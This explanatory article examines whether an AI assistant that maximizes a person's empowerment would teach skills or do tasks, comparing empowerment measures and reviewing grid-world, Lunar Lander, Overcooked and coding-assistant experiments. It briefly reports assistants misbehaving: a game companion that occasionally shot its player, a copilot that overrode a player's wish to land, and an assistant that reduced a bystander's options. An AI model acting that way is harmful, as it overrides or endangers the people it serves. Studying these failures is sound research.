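# Teaching Skills or Doing Tasks: What an Empowerment-Maximizing AI Assistant Should Do for a Person

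## What does it mean for an assistant to maximize a person's empowerment?

In artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence future states of the world. Researchers first used it as a goal for robots and simulated creatures that had no particular task. Since the mid-2010s, some have proposed that an AI assistant should maximize the empowerment of the person it serves. Such an assistant would act so that the person can bring about as wide a range of outcomes as possible, regardless of which outcomes the person wants.

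Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), describe a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could move the objects aside or carry the person. Du and colleagues think either may be appropriate, depending on the context, and they admit that the line between assisting people and solving the task for them is not clear. Their own robot is meant to clear the path and let the person walk.

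A robot could also teach the person to shift heavy objects with a lever. Teaching takes longer today, and the effort is wasted if the hallway never fills up again, but the person keeps the skill after the robot is gone. If the robot does the carrying instead, the person gets to the far end at once but learns nothing. Both teaching and doing can widen the range of things a person can bring about, and it is not obvious which an assistant would choose if widening that range were its only goal. The choice may depend on how far ahead the assistant looks and whether it assumes it will always be around to help.

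In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest that their proposed system would probably teach people useful skills, among other things. They offer this as an intuition without proving it, and add that giving the system an incentive to make people less dependent on it would require a further small change to the objective.

### Influence measured in bits

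Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally defined empowerment in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as the amount of control an agent has over the world, as far as the agent can perceive it. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has more control than one with a hundred available actions that all lead to the same result, because the second agent can't affect the outcome.

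Counting actions isn't enough to measure empowerment, because different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv pointed this out in *Empowerment*, another paper of the same year, and used channel capacity, a quantity from information theory, instead. A channel, such as a telephone line, carries a signal from a sender to a receiver and may garble it on the way. Its capacity is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one. For empowerment, the sent signal is the agent's sequence of actions, the channel is the world, and the received signal is what the agent perceives some steps later. If an observer could work out the agent's actions from the outcome alone, then a lot of information got through, and the agent had a lot of control.

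In symbols, with A for the actions and S for the later state:

Empowerment = max [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

H stands for entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is large when the agent can produce many different outcomes. The second term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the actions are known, so it is large when actions have unpredictable effects. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions.

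If each choice always leads to its own outcome, the second term is zero, and the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A person who can reliably choose between 2 outcomes has 1 bit, 4 outcomes give 2 bits, and 16 give 4. Each additional bit requires doubling the number of outcomes, so going from 2 to 4 adds as much as going from 8 to 16. Unreliability lowers the total. If an elevator with two buttons goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, its passenger has about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it goes to the wrong floor half the time, the passenger has zero bits, even though the elevator still reaches both floors.

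Empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it actually does. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, even if it never jumps.

Klyubin and colleagues tried the definition on a simulated agent that moves around a grid, and one of their results is relevant to the hallway. On an open grid with a horizon of five steps, the agent has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere. A box that the agent cannot move gets in its way and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86 bits when the agent is nearby. If the agent can push the box, the figure rises instead, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's final position as well as its own. Removing the box would only bring the agent back to 5.93 bits. When the researchers left the box's position out of the agent's perception, the pushable box added nothing, so the result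 depends heavily on what the designer counts as an outcome.

### How far ahead the assistant looks

An empowerment figure in bits means little without the horizon, the number of steps over which the actions may take effect. On the open grid, an agent that can stay put or move one cell at a time can be in any of 5 cells after one step (2.3 bits), 13 cells after two steps (3.7 bits), and 221 cells after ten steps (7.8 bits).

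The horizon also changes which actions look worthwhile. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Christoph Salge, a longtime empowerment researcher, described a computer-game companion his group had built to protect a human player's empowerment as well as its own. The companion looked only two or three steps ahead, and within that horizon a wounded player could do everything a healthy one could. If the player had ten health points, the companion therefore gave no weight to the loss of the first eight or nine, and it occasionally shot the player itself. The group fixed the problem by making lost health reduce the player's abilities, but Salge noted that a longer horizon could have fixed it too.

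Later work mostly replaces the fixed number of steps with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, that gives less weight to each further step into the future. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses γ twice. It first measures how much the person's present action reveals about a state some random number of steps ahead. On average, that is around 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and around 100 when it is 0.99. It then adds up this influence over all future moments, multiplying the influence t steps from now by γ to the power t. The paper computes the influence from how the person and the assistant actually behave, and calls this effective empowerment. Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors, one for how long a person takes to reach a goal and one for how much weight the AI gives to power that people will have later.

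The choice of γ greatly affects whether an assistant has reason to teach. Suppose a lesson would increase a person's influence fifty steps from now. With γ at 0.9, one bit of influence at that distance counts for about half a percent of a bit today, so the assistant would have almost no reason to give the lesson unless the increase were enormous. With γ at 0.99, the same bit counts for about 60 percent.

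Long time horizons require a lot of computation, which is one reason the early demonstrations used short ones. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, call the time horizon "the central free parameter" of the calculation. They thought their method could get a robot to stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit. The robot would have to look much further ahead to handle things that are unwelcome in the short run but good for a person in the long run, as much of education is.

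### Help without guessing the goal

The more familiar kind of assistant works out what a person wants and then helps them get it. In an assistance game, the standard formal version of this approach, a human and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the machine must infer it from the human's behavior. This is difficult because people make mistakes, change their minds, and don't always know what they want. The designer may also have left the person's real goal out of the set of goals the machine considers.

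Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal wrongly infers that it is B, opens B, and leaves the person stuck. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment does not need to infer the goal. It opens B and C because each gives the person a new place to go. Opening A or D would not add another, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

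The researchers acknowledge that ignoring a person's goals has drawbacks. Du and colleagues found that inferring the goal works better when the assistant can do it accurately. Myers and colleagues raise a different concern, that people often want things that reduce their options. A family that has a child gives up many possible vacations, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to talk them out of having the child.

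Still, the idea is appealing. Myers and colleagues compare the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions without prescribing how the child's life should turn out. The comparison suggests teaching, since good parents help their children learn to do things for themselves, but the formula may not. More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models, with an assistant that does part of the work itself, writing the predictable parts of a program and leaving the design decisions to the programmer.

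Empowerment began as something an agent maximizes for itself. Salge and Polani extended it to humans while looking for a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people but rely on words like "harm" whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They kept the robot's own empowerment as a stand-in for self-preservation and added the human's empowerment, which is the channel capacity from the human's actions to the human's perceptions. The robot chooses its own actions to make the human's empowerment large. In one simulation, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks the human's way. The robot has an incentive to stand in the beam so that the human can get past, but only when the human is close enough to use the gap.

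This makes the robot part of the world through which the person acts. If the robot responds consistently to someone's gestures, its responses become outcomes that the person can choose, and Salge and Polani observe that the robot then amplifies what the person does. They reasonably regard this as a benefit, but it complicates the hallway example. If the robot carries people to a spot it chooses, they have only one possible outcome and therefore zero bits of empowerment. If it carries them to whichever of sixteen rooms they name, they have 4 bits, as many as if they could walk to all sixteen.

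### With the assistant and without it

The two people in that comparison are in very different positions if the robot breaks down. A person's assisted power is what they can bring about while the AI is helping, and their unassisted competence is what they can bring about when it is absent.

Suppose a driver new to a city can reach any of sixteen places with a navigation app, but only two without it. That driver has 4 bits of assisted power and 1 bit of unassisted competence. If the driver memorizes all sixteen routes, unassisted competence rises by 3 bits, but assisted power stays the same because the driver could already reach every place with the app. If an assistant is scored only on what the driver can do with the app, teaching the routes adds nothing to its score, and the time spent on the lessons counts as a loss.

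Using the app is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or an AI, to reduce mental work. People worry that offloading leads to skill atrophy, the loss of unassisted competence through lack of practice. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024), Macnamara and colleagues point out that someone who still does a task can lose skill in just the parts that a machine has taken over. They cite a test of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with the autopilot on. The pilots' manual control was rusty but mostly intact. They had become much worse at keeping track of where the airplane was and what to do next.

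The evidence that using GPS harms drivers' spatial memory is suggestive but rather thin. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal on virtual mazes without GPS. Those who had used GPS more over their lifetimes had worse spatial memory. Among the thirteen drivers retested about three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. The heavier users had not turned to GPS because they thought their sense of direction was poor, which counts against the explanation that bad navigators use more GPS. But thirteen people is a very small sample, and the researchers did not randomly assign drivers to use GPS or go without it. In *Get the unbalance right*, a study of route planning with and without aids, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) describe concerns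 about long-term harm from offloading as still mainly speculative.

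## Do measures of empowerment count a person's own skill?

An assistant that maximizes a measure of empowerment will teach a person only if the measure rises when the person gets better at something. Its choice also depends on whether the calculation assumes that the AI is there to help. If it does, the assistant can raise the score through its own work as well as the person's, so it has no particular reason to prefer teaching.

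A small invented example, which does not come from any of the papers, makes the measures easier to compare. A person sits at a panel of sixteen buttons, each of which always produces its own outcome. The person wants one of the sixteen outcomes, all equally likely, but sometimes presses the wrong button. The chance of pressing the right one is

e^b / (e^b + 15)

and the fifteen wrong buttons share the rest equally. Here e is about 2.718, and b stands for skill. With b at 0, the person is guessing and gets it right one time in sixteen. A novice with b = 2 gets it right 33 percent of the time, and a trained person with b = 4 gets it right 78 percent of the time. This is a case of Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of imperfect choice in which people pick better options more often, but not always. Both *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Heitzig and Potham use it to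 describe people.

### Channel capacity assumes a perfect chooser

The quantity that channel capacity maximizes, H(S) − H(S | A), is the mutual information between the actions A and the later state S, or MI(A; S) for short. In that notation,

Channel capacity = max over p(A) of MI(A; S)

where p(A) is how often the agent takes each action. On the panel, the best p(A) presses every button equally often, which gives 4 bits. The novice and the trained person therefore both have 4 bits, and so does someone who presses at random. None of them needs to be able to find the button they want, because the formula contains no wants.

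An example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows why it makes sense to take the maximum. An agent has a hundred actions, and ninety-nine of them have the same effect. If the agent picks actions at random, it almost never picks the one that differs, and the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit, which is correct for an agent with two distinct choices. But a person who has never noticed that the hundredth action is different also gets 1 bit, and telling them about it does not raise that score. Heitzig and Potham conclude that channel capacity in effect describes fully rational actors.

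Whether a measure of empowerment counts a person's skill depends on where the designer draws the line between the person and the world. Suppose the channel's input is the outcome the person is trying to produce, instead of the button they press. Fumbled presses are then noise, and less noise means more capacity. On this definition the novice has about 0.5 bits and the trained person about 2.4. The ordinary version can also count physical skills. If a model lists swimming across the river as an action only for people who have learned to swim, lessons will raise channel capacity. But Salge and Polani start the channel at the person's actions, which leaves out any skill in choosing among them.

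### Effective empowerment in one step and in many

Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behavior, so it ought to be more sensitive to skill. Myers and colleagues define it as

Effective empowerment = average of Σ γ^t · MI(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the state at that moment, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The vertical bar means that the observer already knows the current state and is asking what the action adds.

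If s⁺ is the next state, the panel again gives 4 bits for everyone. An observer who doesn't know which outcome each person wants will see both the novice and the trained person press all sixteen buttons equally often in the long run, and each press determines the next state. The measure captures how much a person's action determines the outcome, regardless of whether they wanted that outcome.

Skill can even lower the score. If the observer can tell from earlier behavior which outcome the person wants, the trained person's next press is easier to predict and carries only about 1.6 bits, compared with about 3.5 for the novice's. This is plausible because the version of effective empowerment that Myers and colleagues use in their proofs takes the person's full history into account.

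*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses a one-step version of empowerment for code. It sets γ to zero and replaces the mutual information with an upper bound, the entropy of the programmer's next piece of text. A language model estimates that entropy from how predictable the text is, so a standard line of code scores low whether the programmer knows it by heart or would have to look it up. The method assigns low-scoring text to the assistant, but the score doesn't measure whether the programmer would have learned something by writing it.

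A measure of empowerment can reflect a person's skill when it covers many steps. Suppose the person keeps pressing buttons with the same goal, and each new outcome replaces the last one. The first press gives only about 0.05 bits of information about the outcome many presses later if the person is a novice, compared with about 1.6 bits if the person is trained. Later presses have overwritten the first one's direct effect, so it is connected to the later outcome only through the goal behind both. That connection is weak for the novice, whose presses give little information about the goal.

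The same reasoning is at the heart of a theorem that links effective empowerment to how well people do by their own lights. Myers and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) · J

J is the reward the person obtains while working with the robot, averaged over all the goals the person might have. β is the person's rationality, written as b in the button example. The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that the possible rewards are spread evenly over the states of the world, and that every state remains reachable.

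The proof has three steps. First, a single action no longer matters in itself far enough into the future, because the person and the robot will have done so much else since. Second, the action can then reveal no more about the distant future than it reveals about the person's goal. Third, there is a limit to how much a Boltzmann-rational person's actions can reveal about their goal, and it grows with the square of β. Someone whose actions have nothing to do with their goals therefore has no effective empowerment over the long run, however many actions they can choose from.

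High effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward, which is reassuring for an assistant's designer. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that raising a person's skill raises their effective empowerment, since greater skill raises the limit on effective empowerment but not necessarily its value. The theorem also treats β as a constant, so it doesn't model learning. And because J measures what the person achieves with the robot, J may be high even when the person contributes very little.

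There is some evidence from AI systems, though not from people, that the many-step version tracks ability in practice. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the effective empowerment of language models acting on their own in puzzles and on websites. In one test, they removed the instruction to reason in writing before each move, and both performance and effective empowerment fell. Effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Bigger puzzles still allowed a great deal of control, but the agents used less of it, so their effective empowerment fell further below channel capacity.

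On the websites, the measure rose and fell with performance in three of four areas, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Each correlation is based on only four models, and the correlation fell to 0.39 when Song and colleagues pooled all four areas.

The measure's failures may matter more for teaching. In a simulated retail help desk where every model failed at least 93 percent of the tasks, the weaker models scored higher than the stronger ones. They made up various invalid commands that each produced a different error message, and the measure counted this as influence. In another test, a model that visited irrelevant websites in 40 percent of its runs also got a high score. A human beginner's mistakes may be just as varied. If so, a pupil's early progress could lower their effective empowerment at the stage when a teacher has most to offer.

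### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead of information. They introduced their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and their August 2026 paper derives a very similar formula from a list of axioms. A goal g is a set of states that would count as success. The first step is to work out C, the person's capability to attain that goal from the current state s:

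C(s, g) = 1 if s already meets the goal

C(s, g) = γ_h × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, if it does not

C(s, g) = 0 if everything ends with the goal unmet

The averages depend on how a person with that goal would actually behave, mistakes included. The result is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced by the person's own discount factor γ_h for every step it takes. The second step combines the goals into one figure for the person's power:

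I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, whether or not the person currently has them. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favors reliability. With ζ at 2, a person who can choose for certain between two outcomes has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with a different pair of possible outcomes, has four goals, each with a capability of one half. The sum of the squares is 1, so this person has zero bits.

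In the button example, ignoring the discount for time, C is the chance of pressing the right button. The novice has log₂(16 × 0.33²), or 0.8 bits. The trained person has log₂(16 × 0.78²), or 3.3 bits. Someone who presses at random has −4 bits. Heitzig and Potham regard negative values as sensible because, when presses are random, chance has all the power and the person has none. They prefer to set ζ at 2 partly because this makes the scale symmetrical, with 4 bits for complete control over sixteen outcomes and −4 for complete randomness.

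The reward for skill depends on the choice of ζ. Moving from 33 to 78 percent success adds 2.5 bits when ζ is 2, but would add half as much if ζ were 1. Getting faster also counts. If γ_h is 0.9 and a person can reach every goal with certainty in ten steps, cutting that to five steps adds about 1.5 bits.

Knowledge counts too. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples from 2025, a robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, and tells the person which is which, a fully rational person has 1 bit. If the robot keeps the same rule secret, the person can only guess and has −1 bit, which is worse than the zero bits they would have if the robot just did A without asking. Channel capacity is 1 bit whether or not the person knows the rule, because the buttons still control the outcome.

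Goal-attainment power depends heavily on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may appear on the list in many more variations than others. If a designer lists every piano piece as a separate goal but cooking dinner only once, piano lessons will look far more empowering than cooking lessons. Effective empowerment doesn't use such a list, but it has a similar problem because the designer still decides which states of the world count as different.

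### When a planner has a reason to teach

Even if a measure of empowerment rises with a person's skill, an assistant that maximizes it has no reason to teach unless the world model it plans with allows that skill to change. If the model fixes the person's skill, b, at 2, the assistant will predict that lessons can't improve it and that any time spent on them is wasted.

Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers allow the person's rationality to depend on the state of the world, and both note in passing that this would give the robot an incentive to choose states where it is higher. Neither paper works through a lesson, but modeling one would take at least two states, with the lesson moving the person from a state where b is 2 to one where b is 4. After the lesson, the person is more capable of reaching each of the sixteen goals, and has 3.3 bits instead of 0.8 whenever they face the panel. The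 planner weighs those later gains, discounted by its factor γ_r, against whatever the person gives up during the lesson.

This is an incentive to teach, but also to do other things. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system might estimate a person's rationality from observations, and they cite research on detecting mental workload from brain recordings. A person's b may be higher after a good night's sleep or in a quiet room, so a planner that looks for states with a higher b could recommend sleep or a quieter room.

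The assistant could also make the task easier by covering up some of the buttons. Having more options can reduce goal-attainment power, because people who make mistakes make more of them when there is more to choose from. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^b − 1) / (ζ − 1), which is about six for the novice. Covering up ten of the sixteen buttons would raise the novice's power from 0.8 to 1.1 bits, even though the novice could no longer get ten of the outcomes. An assistant maximizing channel capacity would never do this, since it would cut the person's capacity from 4 bits to 2.6. For the trained person, the best number is over fifty, so covering up buttons would only reduce their power. In this example, the lesson raises the novice's power much more than covering up buttons does, but covering them up takes no time.

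Heitzig and Potham model behavior as a mixture of habit and deliberate choice, and b represents skill only in the deliberate part. But much practiced skill is habit, as when an experienced driver brakes without deliberating. To count everything a person gains from practice, a model would also have to let habits improve.

Effective empowerment has a similar requirement. Its formula uses a fixed rule for how the person behaves in each state, so a lesson can change the score only if the state includes what the person has learned. This is possible in principle, because Myers and colleagues allow the state to contain the whole history of the interaction. But an assistant that plans as if the person will never improve has no reason to teach, whichever measure it uses.

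### Help and skill raise the same score

Now suppose an AI joins the person at the panel. The person says which outcome they want, and the AI presses the right button every time. Every goal then has a capability of 1, so goal-attainment power is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. This is true for the novice, the trained person, and someone who knows nothing about the buttons, so training the novice, which added 2.5 bits before, now adds none.

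Heitzig and Potham calculate C by averaging over what will happen given how the person and the robot behave. Myers and colleagues likewise draw the future state s⁺ from the behavior of both. Neither formula separates what the person contributes from what the assistant does, so both measure assisted power.

Imperfect help can substitute for skill. Suppose the AI asks the novice to confirm each press, catches 86 percent of the mistakes, and lets the novice try again each time. If we ignore the extra time, the novice gets the right outcome 78 percent of the time and has 3.3 bits of empowerment, the same as the trained person working alone. If the AI then breaks down, the trained person still has 3.3 bits, but the novice goes back to 0.8.

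Even with an obedient AI, one kind of skill matters, which is knowing what to ask for. If the novice gave the wrong order as often as they pressed the wrong button, the AI would carry out the wrong orders and the novice would be back at 0.8 bits. A lesson in giving clear orders would then add as many bits as the lesson in using the panel did before. So an assistant that maximizes assisted power may well teach people, but it has most reason to teach them how to use the assistant.

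Either formula could measure unassisted competence instead if the designer ran the same calculation with a robot that does nothing. On the panel, this restores the 2.5-bit gain from training. Neither group proposes maximizing unassisted competence, although Heitzig and Potham suggest an optional change that would make the robot plan for its own failure.

The table gives the results for the panel. The many-step figures are for the version in which each press replaces the last outcome.

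| Measure | Novice alone | Trained person alone | Anyone with an AI that carries out every order | Does it rise with skill? | Does it assume the AI is there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | No, unless the designer treats the person's mistakes as noise in the channel | Only if the designer makes the AI part of the world |
| Effective empowerment, one step | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | No, and it can fall if the person's goal is already clear | Yes |
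| Effective empowerment, many steps | 0.05 bits | 1.6 bits | 4 bits | Often, but varied mistakes can raise it too | Yes |
| Goal-attainment power | 0.8 bits | 3.3 bits | 4 bits | Yes | Yes |

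## Have assistants built on empowerment taught people or done tasks for them?

Researchers have built several assistants that maximize a person's empowerment, or something close to it. All of them did part of the task for the person, and none taught the person anything. They pushed blocks aside, unlocked a door, steadied a spacecraft, carried ingredients and typed code. The formulas give reason to expect this, since the assistant's help can raise the score just as the person's skill can. But the tests are weak evidence about whether an assistant would choose to teach or to do the task, because none of the assistants had a way to teach and the person was usually simulated.

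### Clearing the way

Du and colleagues simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The person headed for a goal that the assistant could not see. The assistant could move blocks into neighboring free spaces. It estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted.

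Counting outcomes is slow, and it fails when positions are continuous, because then almost every outcome is different. Du and colleagues also tried a faster proxy that simulates random actions and measures how widely the final states are spread. Someone stuck in a corner ends up in nearly the same place every time, so the spread is small. The proxy is reliable only if chance plays an equal role everywhere. Otherwise, random events in one place could make it look as if the person has more control there.

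The rival assistants tried to infer the goal from the person's moves. Each assistant had 100 trials, and a trial counted as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. These are the results with the person in the center of the grid and a block on each side:

| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
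| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximizes the cheaper stand-in | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed put until time ran out. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would move the block, because that gives the person somewhere else to go. Because it did not guess the goal, the empowerment assistant needed nearly twice as many steps as a goal-inference assistant with the right candidate goals. Its advantage in reliability also depended on the layout. When the person started in a corner behind two blocks, goal inference succeeded at least 90 percent of the time even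 with a bad list of candidates.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeats the test with up to ten blocks. On the harder grids, the assistant from Du and colleagues, which used an easier-to-compute stand-in for empowerment, did worse than one that acted at random. The paper's replacement, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), learns to predict later states both with and without the person's current action as an input. If including the action improves the prediction, the action affected what happened later. The assistant's reward is the size of that improvement, which it learns to increase by trial and error. ESR took longer to learn the two-block grid but did much better on the crowded ones.

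Heitzig and Potham tested goal-attainment power on a small grid with a locked door between the person and the goal. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. It first learned a model of how the person would behave with each goal, then used that model to learn its own behavior. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. Nobody had programmed these steps. The robot found them because each one led toward states where the person could reach more cells.

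Both discount factors in this experiment were 0.99, so the robot took long-term effects into account. It still had no reason to teach, because the grid gave the simulated person no way to open the door. In a real house, a robot might show someone where the key is kept, and the person could then let themselves in for years.

An assistant that does tasks for one person can also hinder someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a simulated bystander to grids with movable boxes. The assistant maximized only its user's effective empowerment. Depending on the version of the test, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the grids. Teaching the user would not have moved any boxes, so it may avoid this drawback of doing tasks. But the user and the bystander both followed fixed rules of behavior,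 so again neither could learn.

### Sharing the work

The assistants on the grids worked beside the person. Du and colleagues also built one that shared the person's controls in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. The assistant, called a copilot, received the player's commands and could change them before they reached the thrusters. It earned a reward for landing at the right spot, though it could not see where that was. It also earned a bonus for empowerment, equal to the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights.

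Twenty people each played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that had no bonus. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17 percent with the other. Based on players' comments, this was partly because the empowerment copilot slowed the lander and kept it stable, so most players could steer to the flags, although they had less control of the side thrusters. Players rated their own control at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

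So the copilot took over the part of flying that beginners find hardest, and it did some of the landing too. Before the study with people, Du and colleagues tested the copilots with simulated pilots, including one that never touched the controls. That pilot landed 9.7 percent of the time with the best empowerment copilot and 5.9 percent with the best ordinary one, and the improvement came entirely from the copilot. A pilot that chose the wrong action three times in ten improved much more, from 8.5 to 30.7 percent.

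The bonus could not have rewarded the copilot for making anyone a better player. It was calculated from random flights, so it would have been the same for an expert and a beginner with the lander in the same position. It also helped only when its weight was small. When Du and colleagues gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. They acknowledge that this can prevent landing altogether. The bonus favored hovering because a lander can reach many more positions from the air than from the ground.

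ESR's main test was a simulated kitchen based on the cooperative video game Overcooked. The simulated human, a program trained to imitate human play, prepared dishes while the assistant moved ingredients and plates. The scores below are for the pair working together in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Assistant that infers the human's reward | Assistant from Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
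|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in every kitchen, but the methods it was compared with were weak. An assistant that acted at random beat the older empowerment method in all three kitchens, and in the cramped room it also easily beat the assistant that inferred the human's reward.

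In the ring-shaped kitchen, ESR learned to wait until the human had put an onion in an empty pot, and then add one of its own. An assistant trying to finish a dish quickly might have gone first to another pot that was nearly full. ESR followed the human's lead because this made the human's action have more effect. A good teacher would also let the pupil choose the pot, but ESR still helped by doing part of the task.

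### Writing the predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the most realistic of these assistants, one that suggests code as a programmer types and lets the programmer accept or reject each suggestion. The training method, Empower, uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation of a half-written program is. It picks the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that much and then stop.

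In the version that people tried, the threshold was a probability of one in sixteen. A run of ten words just meets it if the model gives each word a 76 percent chance. The run ends when the code becomes hard to predict, which is where the researchers expect the programmer to have a real decision to make. The model that estimated the probabilities saw only the code so far, not the problem the program was meant to solve. It could therefore predict routine code, such as a loop that reads commands one at a time, much more confidently than what the program should do with each command.

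Eighteen people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was an untrained language model limited to fairly short suggestions. Fourteen of the eighteen said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 percent of the Empower assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

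These results are good evidence that people prefer an assistant that stops at the right time, but they don't show that the assistant made anyone a better programmer, or even that it was more useful than no assistant. A larger test used language models in place of programmers on 554 problems. The researchers report that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192 percent over an assistant trained to imitate the programmer, but the gain varied a lot between models. With one small model as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved 28 percent of the problems when the assistant was trained with Empower, 10 percent when it was trained to imitate, and 17 percent when it had neither kind of training. With another small model, the figures were 22, 17 and 18 percent. These tests only compared assistants with each other, so they don't show how the programmer would have done alone.

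The researchers' summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for general readers suggests that people like leaving the "easy tasks" to an assistant and keeping the interesting work for themselves.

### Easy for whom?

Empower treats routine code the same way for every user. An experienced programmer probably loses little by letting a machine write the loop that reads a file. But a beginner may still be unsure where the loop should end, and may learn this by writing a few dozen of them. Text that an expert finds predictable may therefore be what a novice needs to practice.

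This is an inference that the 18-person study doesn't test, and it could be wrong. Routine code may teach very little after the first few attempts, and a beginner who doesn't have to type it may have more attention left for the program's design. People can also learn from reading a good suggestion. And since participants rejected more than 90% of suggestions, they presumably still got plenty of practice.

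One could try to fix the problem by having the model predict what this particular person would write. A beginner's code is hard to predict, so the assistant would hold back at first and the beginner would write the loops. Once the beginner could write them reliably, the loops would become predictable and the assistant would take them over. The assistant would therefore give more help as the person improved, which is the opposite of what a teacher does. It would stop people from practicing a skill once they had learned it, which is good only if the skill lasts without practice or the person no longer needs it.

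### No test without the assistant afterwards

Of the assistants described so far, only the Lunar Lander copilot and the Empower coding assistant worked with real people. Both studies had people work alone only at the beginning. The lander players had 25 practice rounds, partly to keep later learning from distorting the results, and the researchers varied the order of the two copilots for the same reason. This makes sense for comparing copilots, but it treats learning as a source of error. The programmers worked alone for 25 minutes before they saw either assistant.

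Neither study reports a final round without help, so it is unknown whether the players or programmers became more or less competent on their own. Measuring the assistant's effect on their competence would require both that round and a comparison group that practiced alone for the same length of time, because people improve at a game just by playing it.

Newer work on empowerment has not filled the gap. Yang and colleagues used only simulated people. Heitzig and Potham (2026) added theory but no experiments, and they list tests with real people as future work. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring skill because it equates empowerment with the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state. Its agent learned to build a house in Crafter, a survival game, but the skills and empowerment were the agent's own, and there was no person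 for it to help.

Researchers who set out to improve people's skills made learning or skill part of the objective instead of relying on empowerment to produce it. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how well people drove in a simulator without assistance. Their system maximizes a mix of task performance and an estimate of how much the driver can learn from each situation. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the person's motor skill the main objective.

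## When does teaching give a person more power than doing the task?

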